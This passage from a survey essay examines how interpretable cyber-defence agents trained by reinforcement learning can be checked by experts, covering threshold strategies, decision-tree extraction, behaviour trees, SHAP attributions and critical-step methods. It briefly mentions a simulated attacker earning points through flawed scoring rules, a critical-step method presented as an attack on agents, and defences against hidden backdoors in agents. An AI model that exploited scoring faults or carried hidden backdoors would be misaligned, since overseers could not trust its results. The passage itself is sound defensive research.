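Intrusions lasted an average of 2 steps (one minute) against the learned defender and 3 steps (a minute and a half) against a baseline that took an action whenever Snort had dropped 100 packets. A cruder baseline, which acted on any alert, brought the average close to zero, but only because it tended to use up its whole list of actions, including the final block, before any intrusion began. Intrusion length is therefore a poor measure by itself. The traffic figures are more informative. The learned defender blocked more of the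 attacker's traffic than the Snort baseline did, and only slightly more of the clients'. Both baselines also did worse as the attacker learned, while the learned defender improved.

None of this shows whether restricting the defender to thresholds worsens its final performance, since a method that learns more slowly may still end up with a better strategy. An experiment in Hammar's thesis gives better evidence. It uses the single-player version of the game, with up to three defensive actions and three scripted attackers of increasing skill. Hammar trained both thresholds and a neural network, using PPO, the method used in 2020, for the network. Both came close to the best possible score within an hour, and the thresholds got there sooner. In this game, at least, an organisation would have lost almost no performance by requiring the readable strategy.

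The thesis also has results an analyst could use. The learned defenders did best against the novice attacker, who set off the most alerts. Against the two more skilled attackers, they were more likely to act before any intrusion had begun.

### What the expert still has to check

A critic could say that Hammar and Stadler made the strategy easy to read by moving the difficulty elsewhere. This criticism has a good deal of merit, though some of the difficulty has moved to places where security staff are better equipped to deal with it.

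The theorem describes best responses, but T-FP returns an average of many best responses. After 500 iterations, the average covers roughly 500 sets of thresholds, or about 3,500 numbers. Each set makes the defender more likely to act as the belief rises, so the average does too, and an expert can read it as seven rising curves, one for each number of actions left. However, the curves don't show how often the defender draws a threshold, which also affects its behaviour. Suppose half the stored thresholds are 0.3 and half are 0.7, and the belief stays at 0.5 for ten steps, or five minutes. If the defender draws one threshold at the start of the game, there is a 50 per cent chance that it does nothing in that time. If it draws a new one at every step, the chance is less than 1 in 1,000, even though the curve is the same. Hammar and Stadler define a strategy as a probability of acting for each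 belief and number of actions left, which points to a new draw at every step, whereas the usual convergence proof for fictitious play assumes one draw per game. An expert would need to ask which method the software uses.

An organisation could instead use one set of thresholds and have a rule that fits on a page, but it would lose the protection that randomness gives against an attacker who can work out the rule. Hammar and Stadler measured exploitability only for the averaged strategy, so it is not known how much more exploitable a single set of thresholds would be.

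With the smooth curve, small probabilities can again add up over many steps, which is the danger Nyberg and Johnson described. If the threshold is 0.5 and the belief stays at 0.4 all day, the defender has a 58 per cent chance of acting at least once. Since the smoothness is there only to help training, the remedy is simply to replace each curve with a sharp step before installing the strategy, and to measure the exploitability again.

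Beliefs are harder to check. Both the starting belief and later updates depend on how ready the attacker is to strike, and a wrong assumption about that changes how the defender responds to the same alerts. In the worked example, the defender acts on the first high count if its starting belief is 0.2, on the second in a row if it is 0.1, and on the third if it is 0.02. The threshold is 0.5 in all three cases, so an expert who had checked only the threshold would have missed the starting belief, which determined when the defender acted.

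The alert distributions matter just as much. Suppose the organisation gains new customers, and the probability of a high count without an intrusion rises from 0.1 to 0.3. After two high counts, the correct belief that an intrusion is under way is about 0.31, but a defender using the old figures calculates 0.8 and acts. Published fits also vary. In the 2023 paper, normal traffic mostly produces counts below 1,000, while in the thesis most of the distribution is spread over counts up to 5,000. A count of 3,000 would look alarming under the earlier fit but might be unremarkable under the later one.

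A security team can still investigate these questions. Staff can count last month's alerts and compare them with the fitted curve, and they can redo the belief calculation by hand from the logs. They may not be able to find out how often attackers start, but they can see that the figure is assumed and test how much the result depends on it.

Hammar and Stadler wrote the list of actions by hand, in order from lowest to highest cost, and the defender learns only when to take the next one. In the 2022 paper they call the model "simplistic" for this reason. The defender drops traffic that triggers low-priority alerts before traffic that triggers high-priority ones. Many analysts would probably want the reverse, since high-priority alerts are more likely to come from an attack. Swapping those two actions would not change the learned thresholds, because the model represents an action only by its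 place in the list, and its cost, reward and chance of ending the intrusion all follow from *l*. So the theorem can't help anyone decide whether blocking an address is a sensible response to a stolen password.

Hammar and Stadler suggest that a threshold could also be used to decide when to alert a human operator, who would then choose the response. This more limited use avoids some of these problems, because a badly placed threshold would waste the operator's time or delay a response but would not disconnect the customers.

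### Larger networks and a choice of actions

The stopping game treats the whole network as a single unit that is either under attack or not. In a later study, also a chapter of the thesis, Hammar and Stadler gave each machine its own state and let the defender choose which action to take as well as when. The defender can move a machine to another zone of the network, redirect or block its traffic, shut it down, or revoke access to it.

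The difficulty is the size of the game. Each machine can be unknown to the attacker, discovered or compromised, and if it can also be in any of ten zones, it has 30 possible states. A network of 64 machines, the number in their experiment, then has more than 10⁹⁴ states. They handled this with recursive decomposition, which splits the game into smaller games and then splits those. The network first divides into workflows, groups of machines that together deliver one service, and each workflow then divides into single machines. Under their assumptions, the best responses for the single machines combine into a best response for the whole network, and a computer can calculate them in parallel.

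With three attack states, the belief about a machine is a point in a triangle rather than on a line. The triangle's corners stand for certainty that the machine is unknown, discovered or compromised. The threshold becomes a switching curve that divides the triangle into a region where the defender waits and a region where it acts. An expert could still print this curve and look at it. But the result covers only when to act. It gives no comparably simple form for choosing between actions, such as shutting a machine down or redirecting its traffic.

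The learned strategies again reached low exploitability in both simulation and emulation, while neural fictitious self-play made little progress in the same time. The main advantage for a reviewer is that the parts are separate, so someone responsible for the payroll server can study that server's strategy and ignore the other 63.

However, the separation depends on strong assumptions. Each machine belongs to one workflow, its alerts depend only on its own state, and the attacker's chance of taking it over does not depend on which other machines have already been compromised. Hammar writes that the first assumption can always be met by splitting a shared machine into virtual ones. The last is harder to accept because intruders commonly use one compromised machine to reach the next, and CISA wrote its incident playbook with such movement in mind. Under the decomposition, if an attacker takes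 over the web server in front of the payroll database, the defender's belief about the database doesn't change until the database produces suspicious alerts of its own. Most security analysts would find that strange, and they could spot the problem by reading the assumptions, without running a simulation.

### A successor without thresholds

Thresholds have not carried over to every problem this group has studied. For the second CAGE Challenge, Hammar's thesis uses tree search, in which a program explores possible futures before each move. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same challenge, also without thresholds. Its method is motivated by the problem of policies going stale. Alert patterns shift with service load and system configuration, so a fixed policy soon either misses attacks or overreacts to harmless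 alerts.

Their method first groups similar states together. Ten copies of a service, each either safe or compromised, have 1,024 possible states. If the copies sit in two zones, and the defender asks only whether each zone contains a compromised copy, there are four grouped states. The method then rounds the defender's beliefs over these grouped states to a finite set. If each probability is rounded to the nearest quarter, there are 35 possible beliefs, and the computer finds a good action for each. The result in this small case is a table of 35 rows, which an expert could read in full.

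Rather than simply follow the table, the defender uses an up-to-date model of the network before each decision to simulate the likely results of each available action, then picks the one with the lowest expected cost. This method, called rollout, lets the defender adapt within seconds without retraining. Hammar and colleagues report that it matches or beats the best earlier methods on the CAGE benchmark. They also prove a limit on the error in the estimated costs, and prove that rollout improves on the table under certain conditions.

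These guarantees cover only average cost. To predict the defender's action on a given night, an expert would have to run the same simulations with the same model. The method also assumes that the attacker's strategy is fixed. If it changes, someone has to update the model before the defender can respond. Hammar and colleagues exclude the case where attacker and defender adapt to each other.

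## The view that trained networks should be translated into readable rules

For most defence problems, no theorem gives the form of a good strategy in advance. Some researchers therefore train a neural network with whatever method works best, then fit a set of rules that behaves like it. If the rules are short and match the network closely enough, an expert can read them instead of the weights.

The rules are often a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the attacker has administrator access to a certain server. Each answer leads to another question or to an action. The size of a tree is its number of nodes (questions plus final actions), and its depth is the largest number of questions before an action. Other researchers write the rules as a short program, which can also do arithmetic or compare two machines. A behaviour tree sets the order in which the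 software tries whole tasks, such as analysing a machine or placing a decoy.

### Copying a network into a tree

Much of this work builds on VIPER, an algorithm from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama's *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It works as follows:

1. The network plays a batch of games, and the algorithm records each situation together with the network's action.
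2. The algorithm gives each situation a weight, according to how much a wrong action there would cost.
3. It draws a training set in which situations with larger weights appear more often, and fits a decision tree to that set.
4. The new tree plays the next batch of games. The algorithm labels each situation that arises with the action the network would have taken, and adds it to the earlier records.
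5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds and keeps the tree that performs best.

Step 4 is needed because a tree that makes a mistake can end up in situations that the network never reaches. If the algorithm used only the network's own games, the tree would have no examples from those situations.

The weight of a situation *s* in step 2 is

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward from taking action *a* and then following the network, and *V*(*s*) is the expected total from following the network throughout. Suppose that on a quiet night the network would score 0 and the worst available action, a needless restore, would score −1. The weight is then 1. If the attacker is one step from the operational server, the network might score −1 and the worst action −40, which gives a weight of 39. That situation therefore appears 39 times as often in the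 data used to fit the tree, and more of the tree's questions cover cases where mistakes lose the most reward. PPO networks do not supply *Q*, so Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the network's probability for each action instead.

In the video game Pong, 80 rounds of ten games produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score. DAGGER, an older algorithm that treats all disagreements with the network alike, needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. Harder tasks need bigger trees. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes, which scored 4 per cent less than the network.

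*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that smaller trees could perform as well as VIPER's. But a better algorithm won't help if no tree of a readable size behaves much like the network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree extracted from such a network performs poorly, and it proposes training the tree directly instead. The learner's actions then include choosing the tree's next question, and the neural network is used only to help with training.

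### What a fidelity figure leaves out

Fidelity is how closely a copy matches the original. Researchers often measure it as the share of steps on which the two choose the same action. If a copy agrees on 98 per cent of steps and disagreements are independent, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance, the copy would have to agree on 99.9 per cent of steps.

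Disagreements are probably not independent. One wrong action can lead to a situation for which the tree had few training examples, so its next action is likely to be wrong too. Disagreements would then cluster, so more than 13 per cent of games would have none, but the remaining games would have more on average.

A copy can also reach high agreement without containing any information. If a defender does nothing on 98 per cent of steps, the rule "do nothing" agrees with it 98 per cent of the time. *ReShap* (2026), which measures how often trees and linear formulas agree with networks trained on video games, includes an extreme case. In two of the games, one network's recorded play contained only one action, so a rule that always chose that action would have had perfect fidelity.

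Bastani and colleagues prove that one copy can agree with the network more often than another and still perform worse. Their example amounts to a corridor with a large prize behind a side door near the left-hand end and a slightly smaller prize at the right-hand end. The network walks left and goes through the door. A copy that always walks left agrees with the network at every step except at the door, which it walks past, so it wins nothing. A copy that always walks right disagrees at almost every step but wins nearly as much as the network. In cyber defence, the door might correspond to the one moment when the defender has to isolate the operational server.

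They also show how to avoid the problem. The loss from the tree's action in a situation is *V*(*s*) minus *Q* for that action. The expected sum of these losses over the tree's own games is exactly the difference between the network's expected score and the tree's. An expert can therefore ask for a list of the situations that contribute most to the total loss, which is more useful than a percentage. But the result holds only for the opponents in those games.

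### Trees for players that learned together

VIPER was designed for a single learner. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended it to games with several learners, including games in which attackers and defenders had learned against each other. The games involve dots moving on a plane, not computer networks, but one resembles a security problem. In it, two defenders guard two targets, only one of which is real. The adversary does not know which, and the defenders succeed by covering both.

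Milani and colleagues limited the trees to a depth of 6, which allows at most 127 nodes. The simpler of their two methods, IVIPER, builds each agent's tree separately. The other, MAVIPER, grows a team's trees together, one level at a time, using predictions of what the teammates' finished trees will do. When one agent in a team used a MAVIPER tree of depth 6 and the others kept their networks, the team achieved more than 75 per cent of its original performance in every game.

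Coordination made a large difference. With trees of depth 4, IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33 per cent of games against a range of opponents, and MAVIPER's in 77 per cent. The trees help explain the gap, because they show that both of IVIPER's defenders focused mostly on the real target. The defenders therefore often failed to cover the other target, and their movements could help the adversary work out which one was real. Anyone reviewing a decoy system would want to know about such a leak. Milani and colleagues did not train new adversaries to exploit the finished trees, so the results don't show how exploitable the trees are.

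### Strategies that randomise

An ordinary decision tree is deterministic, so it cannot copy a mixed strategy. In the two-server game, the defender sees nothing that distinguishes one night from another, so the tree chooses the same action every night, presumably "protect the database server". The worst-case expected loss then rises from 3/4 to 1.

VIPER's weights would not reveal the problem. Against the equilibrium attacker, both of the defender's actions have an expected loss of 3/4, so *V* equals the smallest *Q* and the weight is zero. The algorithm therefore treats the choice as unimportant, which is correct only while the attacker doesn't adapt. The substitute weight used for PPO networks is above zero, but the tree still outputs only one action.

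Scoring a copy by how often it agrees with the network can give an exploitable tree a higher fidelity score than a perfect copy. Suppose the network and a perfect copy each protect the database server with probability 3/4, choosing independently each night. They make the same choice on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 per cent of nights, while a tree that always protects the database server agrees with the network on 75 per cent. To compare randomising strategies fairly, researchers have to compare the probabilities themselves.

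A tree can end in probabilities instead of single actions. In the two-server game this adds only one number, but real defenders have many more options. In *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024) cut the 145 possible actions in the second CAGE Challenge to 52 that they considered meaningful. Choosing among 52 actions takes 51 independent probabilities at each endpoint, and a tree of depth 6 has up to 64 endpoints, so an expert could have to check up to 3,264 numbers.

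The numbers can also be ambiguous. Suppose an endpoint covers two equally common situations, and the network always isolates the server in one and never does in the other. The tree gives a 50 per cent chance of isolation in both. An expert who reads "50 per cent" can't tell whether the network randomises or the tree is missing a question that would separate the two situations.

### Rules for network defenders

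In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) built a different kind of tree for a defender that protects a data server on a network of about 45 machines. Each node is an action, and each branch shows how likely the defender is to follow it next. They simulated many runs of the trained network from the present situation and grouped the runs in which its next action was the same. An analyst can read the tree as a plan in which the defender keeps scanning the first local network in most cases and cleans a workstation only after finding malware.

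This plan is valid only from the simulations' starting situation. It also tends to end where an expert would most want it to continue. In another of their experiments, on planning vaccine deliveries, the method stopped extending any branch that fewer than 250 of 2,000 simulated runs had reached. With those settings, the tree would give no further plan for any course of events with less than a one-in-eight chance, which would include most serious intrusions. The vaccine trees scored 1.6 per cent lower than the network. The main text gives no comparable figure for the cyber task.

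A much cruder summary can still expose a fault. *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense* (Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues, 2026) lists the action that defenders in the fourth CAGE Challenge chose most often at each stage of an attack on a machine. The list shows that the defenders often kept analysing a machine after the attacker had gained full control of it, when they should have been removing the attacker. But a defender couldn't use the list as a strategy, because it can't see which stage the attacker has reached. The list also leaves out the choice to do nothing, so it doesn't show how often the defenders failed to act.

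Researchers can also write part of the strategy by hand. Some defenders in the second CAGE Challenge consist of two specialist networks, one for each active scripted attacker, and a controller that decides which specialist to use. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied diagrams of the attackers' behaviour and replaced a learned controller with a one-sentence rule. If the attacker scans two different hosts within the first four steps, it is the one that explores the whole network; otherwise, either it is the one that heads straight for the operational server or there is no attacker. The rule identified both attackers every time, whereas the learned controller had recognised the direct attacker in 77 per cent of games and the exploring one in none.

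Nobody extracted this rule from the learned controller, and a faithful copy of that controller would have kept its errors. The rule is also short enough that its weakness is obvious. The defender applies the rule only once, so it would mistake an exploring attacker that delayed its second scan until the fifth step for the direct one, and would choose the wrong specialist. Over 100 steps against the exploring attacker, the right specialist averaged about −18, while the two versions of the wrong one averaged −145 and −270.

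The fourth CAGE Challenge provides similar evidence. According to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), one entry combined three learned strategies with a top level based on expert knowledge, and did better than a single PPO strategy trained for the whole job.

Potteiger and colleagues used a behaviour tree for the top level. At each step, the software runs through the tree from the top. It first checks whether the attacker has changed approach and, if so, switches strategy. It then chooses whether to analyse, place a decoy or remove the intruder, and does so. The researchers found this structure with genetic programming, breeding random trees and keeping the best. They ran the search in a simple game where a fire spreads across ten connected nodes. The winning tree scored −19.45, the same as a tree written by an expert, so the search saved labour but did not improve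 on the expert's design.

The behaviour tree shows an operator when the defender changes strategy and what type of action it takes. It does not explain why the defender restores one server and leaves another alone, because neural networks still make that choice. Another network identifies the likely attacker from the last five observations. Against an attacker that switched from exploring to attacking directly, the complete defender averaged −19.56, compared with −32.03 for the contest's winning entry. Against attackers that did not switch, it did slightly worse than the winner. The winning entry checked the attacker's identity only at the start, so the gain probably came from checking it repeatedly, which software can do without a behaviour tree.

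Later versions contain more networks. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, 2026) adds some that predict what the attacker has just done. An analyst could compare those predictions with the logs, but would have more unreadable networks to review. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) is the same research group's closest approach to self-play. The researchers trained attackers against existing defenders, then retrained the defenders in response. The attackers' new actions included a stealthy exploit that the defender notices 10 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary exploit. The behaviour tree in that study sets the attacker's rewards and does not make the defender easier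 to read.

| Study | What an expert can read | What chooses the actions | Attackers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mern and colleagues | Likely next actions from one starting situation | A network, which the tree can restrict | Built into the simulation |
| Rigoni and colleagues | The most common action at each stage of an attack | Networks | Scripted |
| Foley and colleagues | A one-sentence rule for recognising the attacker | Two specialist networks | Scripted |
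| Potteiger and colleagues (2024) | The order of tasks and the type of each action | Networks, with a fixed rule for decoys | Scripted |

None of these four defenders learned through self-play, and none uses only readable rules. The evidence that small decision trees can replace neural networks trained against learning opponents comes from Milani and colleagues' experiments with moving dots.

### Is a large tree any easier to check?

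*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the main objection to VIPER. VIPER's trees are traceable, since anyone can look up the questions that led to a particular action, but people can't work through a deep tree in their heads. The tree for Pong has 769 nodes (384 questions and 385 endpoints), and the running robot's tree is more than twelve times as large.

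How much this matters depends on the job. The Pong trees had a depth of at most 16, so an incident handler could trace any action of a similar defender in at most 16 steps. An auditor who wants to know when such a defender isolates the payroll server could have a computer list every path that ends in that action. Neither is possible with the raw weights of a network. But someone who has to predict the defender's behaviour during an incident needs a much smaller tree, closer to the limit that Milani and colleagues set.

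People who favour translation also reply that an organisation can install the tree in place of the network. Experts then read the same rules that run, and it no longer matters how closely the tree matches the network. The tree itself can also be checked and corrected. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that played a simplified version of Pong perfectly in tests. An automated check then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers added a question at the top of the tree to send such cases to a safer action, and a second check found no more failures.

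The original network did not have that fault. If the tree had only explained the network, an expert would have reported a problem the running system did not have, and repairing the tree would have achieved nothing. With the tree installed, the running system did have the fault, and repairing it was as simple as changing a line in a playbook.

This is a good reply where the tree is small and performs well. It isn't yet available for most of the defenders in the table, because networks still choose their actions. As a compromise, Mern and colleagues keep the network running but let it choose only actions on the tree's current branch. The analyst then knows that the defender will follow one of the tree's paths, at least until it reaches the end and the software builds a new tree.

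The objection about inputs remains even if the tree is installed. In Pong, the neural network played from the screen image, while the tree received prepared measurements such as the ball's position and speed. The second CAGE Challenge also gives the defender prepared inputs. For each of 13 machines, two bits describe suspicious activity and two describe the attacker's level of access. An analyst can easily understand a rule based on those bits, but on a real computer network, other software would have to work out the attacker's access from unreliable alerts. If that software got the access level wrong, the tree's rules would still be readable but would lead to the wrong action.

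Even a small decision tree can be meaningless if its inputs have not been put into a readable form. *ReShap* reports a study in which people answered four questions about a tree, using values such as 15111.683 for "Feature 12". They could follow the branches without knowing what the feature was, so correct answers would not show that a security expert could judge whether the rule was sensible.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a further limit. Its defender is a graph neural network that can work on computer networks with different layouts. The researchers tried to copy it into a decision tree, but the tree's inputs referred to the particular machines of one network, so the tree did not fully represent the general strategy. An organisation using such a tree would need to extract a new one and have an expert review it each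 time it added a server. The researchers suggest looking for rules that apply to any machine of a given kind, but they did not attempt this.

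## The view that experts can check a network from replays and explanations

Some researchers keep the trained network as it is and study its behaviour. They replay its games step by step, count what it does over thousands of games, and use separate methods to calculate which inputs or moves mattered most. These techniques don't require a theorem about the game or a small decision tree that copies the network. The organisation loses no performance, because it runs the network it trained.

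### Stepping through an intrusion

*A System for Interactive Examination of Learned Security Policies* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) describes a web tool that works like a programmer's debugger. The user can pause a game at any point and move forward one step at a time. On the left of the screen, one plot shows the defender's belief about the state of the network and the probability that the defender will act, and another shows the measurements the defender receives. On the right, a map of the network shows how far the attacker has got. The games can come from a simulation or from recorded attacks on emulated machines. The defender is a neural network trained with PPO, and it is the only player that learns.

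Hammar and Stadler built the tool because average scores do not show how good strategies differ from bad ones or what a strategy does in unusual cases. In their demonstration, when the attacker ran a port scan, which tries a machine's ports to see which services respond, the measurements jumped and the defender became very likely to act. A ping scan, which only checks which machines answer, left the measurements unchanged, so the defender missed it. When the attacker stayed passive for a long time, the defender could mistake ordinary client traffic for an attack and take defensive action.

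The two failures need different fixes. More training would not help the defender detect the ping scan, because its inputs are the same with or without the scan. The organisation would need another sensor or detection rule. The false alarm must come from the strategy or from the assumptions behind it. Hammar and Stadler do not give a cause, but the defender may have learned to act as if an attack will have begun by a certain time. An analyst could test this explanation by replaying the same client traffic early and late in a game.

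The tool is also useful for mixed strategies, because the plot shows the probabilities that a log leaves out. However, the researchers could map the attacker's progress only because they ran the attack themselves. During a real intrusion, an analyst would have only the left half of the screen, where a minute with a missed ping scan looks the same as a minute with no attack activity.

### Counting actions over thousands of games

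A person can step through perhaps a few dozen games. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, recorded 9,000 games for each of two defenders from the second CAGE Challenge, the winner Cardiffuni and third-placed Mindrake. Both had trained against the contest's scripted attackers, so neither learned through self-play.

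Kiely and colleagues' action counts did not include the situations in which each entry acted. Claypoole and colleagues recorded those situations by saving the true state of 12 machines before every defensive move, which let them compare a machine's state before and after each action. When attacker and defender acted on the same machine in the same step, it was impossible to tell from the record which of them had caused a change, so the clearest evidence comes from steps in which they acted on different machines.

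Two of the defender's actions can evict an attacker. Remove works only if the attacker has ordinary user access to the machine, and it carries no penalty. Restore also evicts an attacker with privileged access, but the defender loses 1 point for using it.

Remove made up about 56 per cent of Cardiffuni's actions. But only 0.26 per cent of its actions were Removes on a machine where the attacker had user access, so roughly one Remove in 200 could have achieved anything. Claypoole and colleagues call this "especially devastating" to Cardiffuni, which seems too strong, since Cardiffuni won. A useless Remove only wastes a turn, and replays of single games show that Cardiffuni typically chose it when there was no successful attack to respond to. Mindrake placed decoys at those times. Cardiffuni's habit was not visible in its contest score, but on a real network Remove would mean terminating suspicious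 processes, and a defender that tried this on more than half its moves could do a lot of damage.

The defenders also seem to have used Restore too much. In about 65 to 70 per cent of cases, the attacker had only user access, so Remove would have worked without the penalty. This criticism relies partly on hindsight, because the defenders could not be certain how much access the attacker had. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the attacker has privileged access to a server. Restore always carries a 1-point penalty. Trying Remove first usually carries none, but if the attacker has privileged access, the defender loses 1 point for the extra step and 1 for the Restore it still needs. The expected loss is therefore 2/3 of a point, which is less than the penalty for Restore. The advantage disappears if the extra step gives a privileged attacker a 10 per cent chance of disrupting the operational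 server, which carries a 10-point penalty. An expert would have to look at where these Restores happened before calling them mistakes.

Decoys blocked up to 94 per cent of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access directly, though they often led to more exploits that gave user access. The number of successful exploits did not fall steadily as machines gained decoys. For Mindrake, this uneven pattern almost disappeared when Claypoole and colleagues separated the users' machines, which mostly had no decoys when attacked, from the enterprise servers, which always had some. An analyst who saw only the combined counts might have concluded that an extra decoy can make a machine less safe.

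The attackers in the same records were weak opponents. Between 40 and 45 per cent of their attempts to gain privileged access were on machines where they already had it. After a failed attack on a service, they tended to attack the same service again. An attacker that learned to recognise decoys would probably lower the 94 per cent figure.

### Which inputs led to an action

Counts show what a defender did, but they don't show what it was reacting to. Attribution methods give each input a score for its influence on an action. A common one, SHAP, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payment fairly among the members of a team:

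$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of *n* inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the average output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the others take values from comparison examples. The score for input *i* is the average change in *v*(*S*) from adding *i* to *S*, over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

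Suppose a defender isolates a server after seeing failed logins and odd traffic, and the comparison examples contain neither. The table gives the probability of isolation under two possible strategies.

| Signals present | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Failed logins only | 30% | 55% |
| Odd traffic only | 20% | 45% |
| Both | 90% | 90% |

Under strategy A, the failed logins add 20 percentage points if they come first and 70 if they come second, so their score is the average, 45. The odd traffic adds 10 or 60, so its score is 35. Under strategy B, the logins always add 45 and the traffic always adds 35, which gives the same scores. But strategy A usually isolates a server only after both signals appear, while strategy B will probably isolate one because of failed logins alone. An expert who saw only the scores could not tell which strategy the organisation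 had.

Foley and colleagues applied SHAP to their specialist networks for the second CAGE Challenge to check that the defenders were protecting the network and had not found an unintended way to score well. They grouped the inputs into three kinds: the attacker's access to each machine, whether the attacker had scanned it, and whether the defender's previous action had succeeded. SHAP scores were highest for access, followed by scans and then the previous action.

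They also removed each kind of information and measured the effect on performance. Two of their specialists had trained against the attacker that heads straight for the operational server. Without information about the previous action, one's average score fell from about −14 to −30 and the other's from −13 to −41. This was the lowest-ranked input, so an engineer who dropped it to simplify the system would have doubled or tripled the losses. For one of these specialists, removing the scan information seems to have hurt performance most, even though SHAP had ranked access first.

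The two results are consistent because SHAP measures an input's influence on the choice of action, while removal measures its effect on the final score. Information about the previous action may seldom change what the defender does, but it matters a great deal when an attempt to evict the attacker has just failed.

Foley and colleagues conclude from the high ranking of access information that the defenders are aware of the need to remove attackers from machines. The ranking doesn't establish this, because a defender that restored the wrong machine whenever it detected an attacker would also depend heavily on access information. The defenders' good contest scores make that behaviour unlikely, but they are separate evidence from the ranking.

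### Which steps decided the game

After a defence fails, an expert may be less interested in why the defender took one action than in which action lost the game. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a group of methods that pick out the most important time steps, states or actions in a recorded game. One of them, *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021), trains a second model to predict the final reward from the record of a game. The last stage of this model is a weighted sum over the time steps, and the prediction depends most on the steps with large weights.

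Guo and colleagues tested this on Pong and two games between simulated human figures. When they forced the Pong player to act at random at 30 steps that the model marked as important, the player's win rate fell by 65 percentage points. Steps chosen by four other methods reduced it by only 20 to 30 points. They present the experiment as an attack, and an attacker could use the same information to decide when to interfere. *PolicyGuard* (2026) later used the model defensively, as part of a method for protecting agents against hidden backdoors. *StateMask* instead learns at which steps an agent can act at random without harm, and treats the remaining steps as critical.

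In the basic version of EDGE, the weights are the same for every game. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *AIRS*, developed a method for security tasks that calculates new weights for each game. The predicted reward is

$$\hat r=b+\sum_{t=0}^{T}\theta(x_t)\,g(x_t)$$

where *x*ₜ summarises the game up to step *t*, and θ and *g* are neural networks. A step is important if θ(*x*ₜ) is far from zero. The method first discards steps whose states have little correlation with the final reward.

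Yu and colleagues used the method to find two faults in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator in which a learning attacker tries to take over a network. In one failed game, the method marked a step in the middle as the most important. The researchers replayed the game up to that step, replaced the attacker's next action with a random one, and let the attacker continue. This time it captured the whole network. In the original game it had kept attacking machines it already controlled. The researchers traced these repeated attacks to the scoring rules, which gave the attacker points for them and did not penalise wasted time.

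After they corrected both rules and retrained the attacker, its success rate rose from 89.3 to 99.7 per cent on one type of network and from 80.5 to 92.5 per cent on another. Microsoft acknowledged the findings. This is the best example of what the approach can do, although the faulty agent was an attacker rather than a defender. The method picked one step out of a long game, a replay confirmed that the step mattered, and people found the cause by reading the rules. Other researchers have found scoring faults in the fourth CAGE Challenge.

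A step can be important without being a mistake. In another task, which involved cheating at cryptocurrency mining, Yu and colleagues made the agent act differently in each of the five states that the method marked most often. Its average reward rose in two cases and fell in three.

In a strategy learned through self-play, the step that decided a loss may still have been a good choice. Suppose the equilibrium defender in the two-server game protects the print server one night and loses the database server. A good critical-step method should mark the decision to protect the print server. But the defender was right to take that risk, and an expert who changed the decision every time would make the strategy exploitable.

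Yu and colleagues limit their method to tasks with one learning agent. To use it on a defender trained through self-play, researchers would have to hold the attacker's strategy fixed and train a new explanation model whenever the defender changed.

### Explanations during training

The methods described so far start from a trained neural network. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) instead record what happens while an agent learns. They trained attackers in CyberBattleSim on computer networks of 12 to 500 machines. One layer of their framework tracks the overall attack, including how much the attacker explores and how its rewards change once it controls half the machines. The other tracks the value the attacker assigns to each action, the errors in its predictions, and the entropy of its strategy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability among the actions.

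On the largest network, the entropy of an attacker trained with PPO stayed high for the first 18 of 50 training episodes, then collapsed towards zero between episodes 19 and 25 while its rewards were still improving. The rewards later fell and did not recover, so a developer watching only the rewards would have noticed the problem later than one who also watched entropy. From episode 28 until the end of training, the attacker's preferred action was always to connect to a Git service (software for storing code).

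Goel and colleagues compared their framework with SHAP and two other methods at episodes 10 and 25. SHAP showed which inputs favoured the chosen action at each episode, but not how the preference had developed between the two episodes. This comparison inevitably favours a method that tracks all of training, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the methods operate at different levels.

The framework could in principle monitor a defender too, but low entropy is not always a fault. The attackers that Hammar and Stadler trained against a scripted defender in 2020 sensibly settled on one action in each situation. The equilibrium defender in the two-server game, however, should keep its probabilities at 3/4 and 1/4, an entropy of 0.81 bits out of a possible 1. In a game that nobody has solved, the right level is unknown, so a sudden fall in entropy is only a reason to investigate. An organisation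 that buys a finished defender may not have the training records.

*DeepXplain* (Phan and Bauschert, 2026) makes explanations part of what the defender learns. The defender receives a graph that shows, for example, which program started another or opened a network connection. The system estimates how far the attack has progressed, then chooses a response. It also identifies the part of the graph that supports its estimate, the earlier moments that most influenced the estimate, and the internal features that most influenced the response.

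During training, the defender tries to maximise

$$J=J_{\text{RL}}-0.1\,L_{\text{align}}+0.05\,C$$

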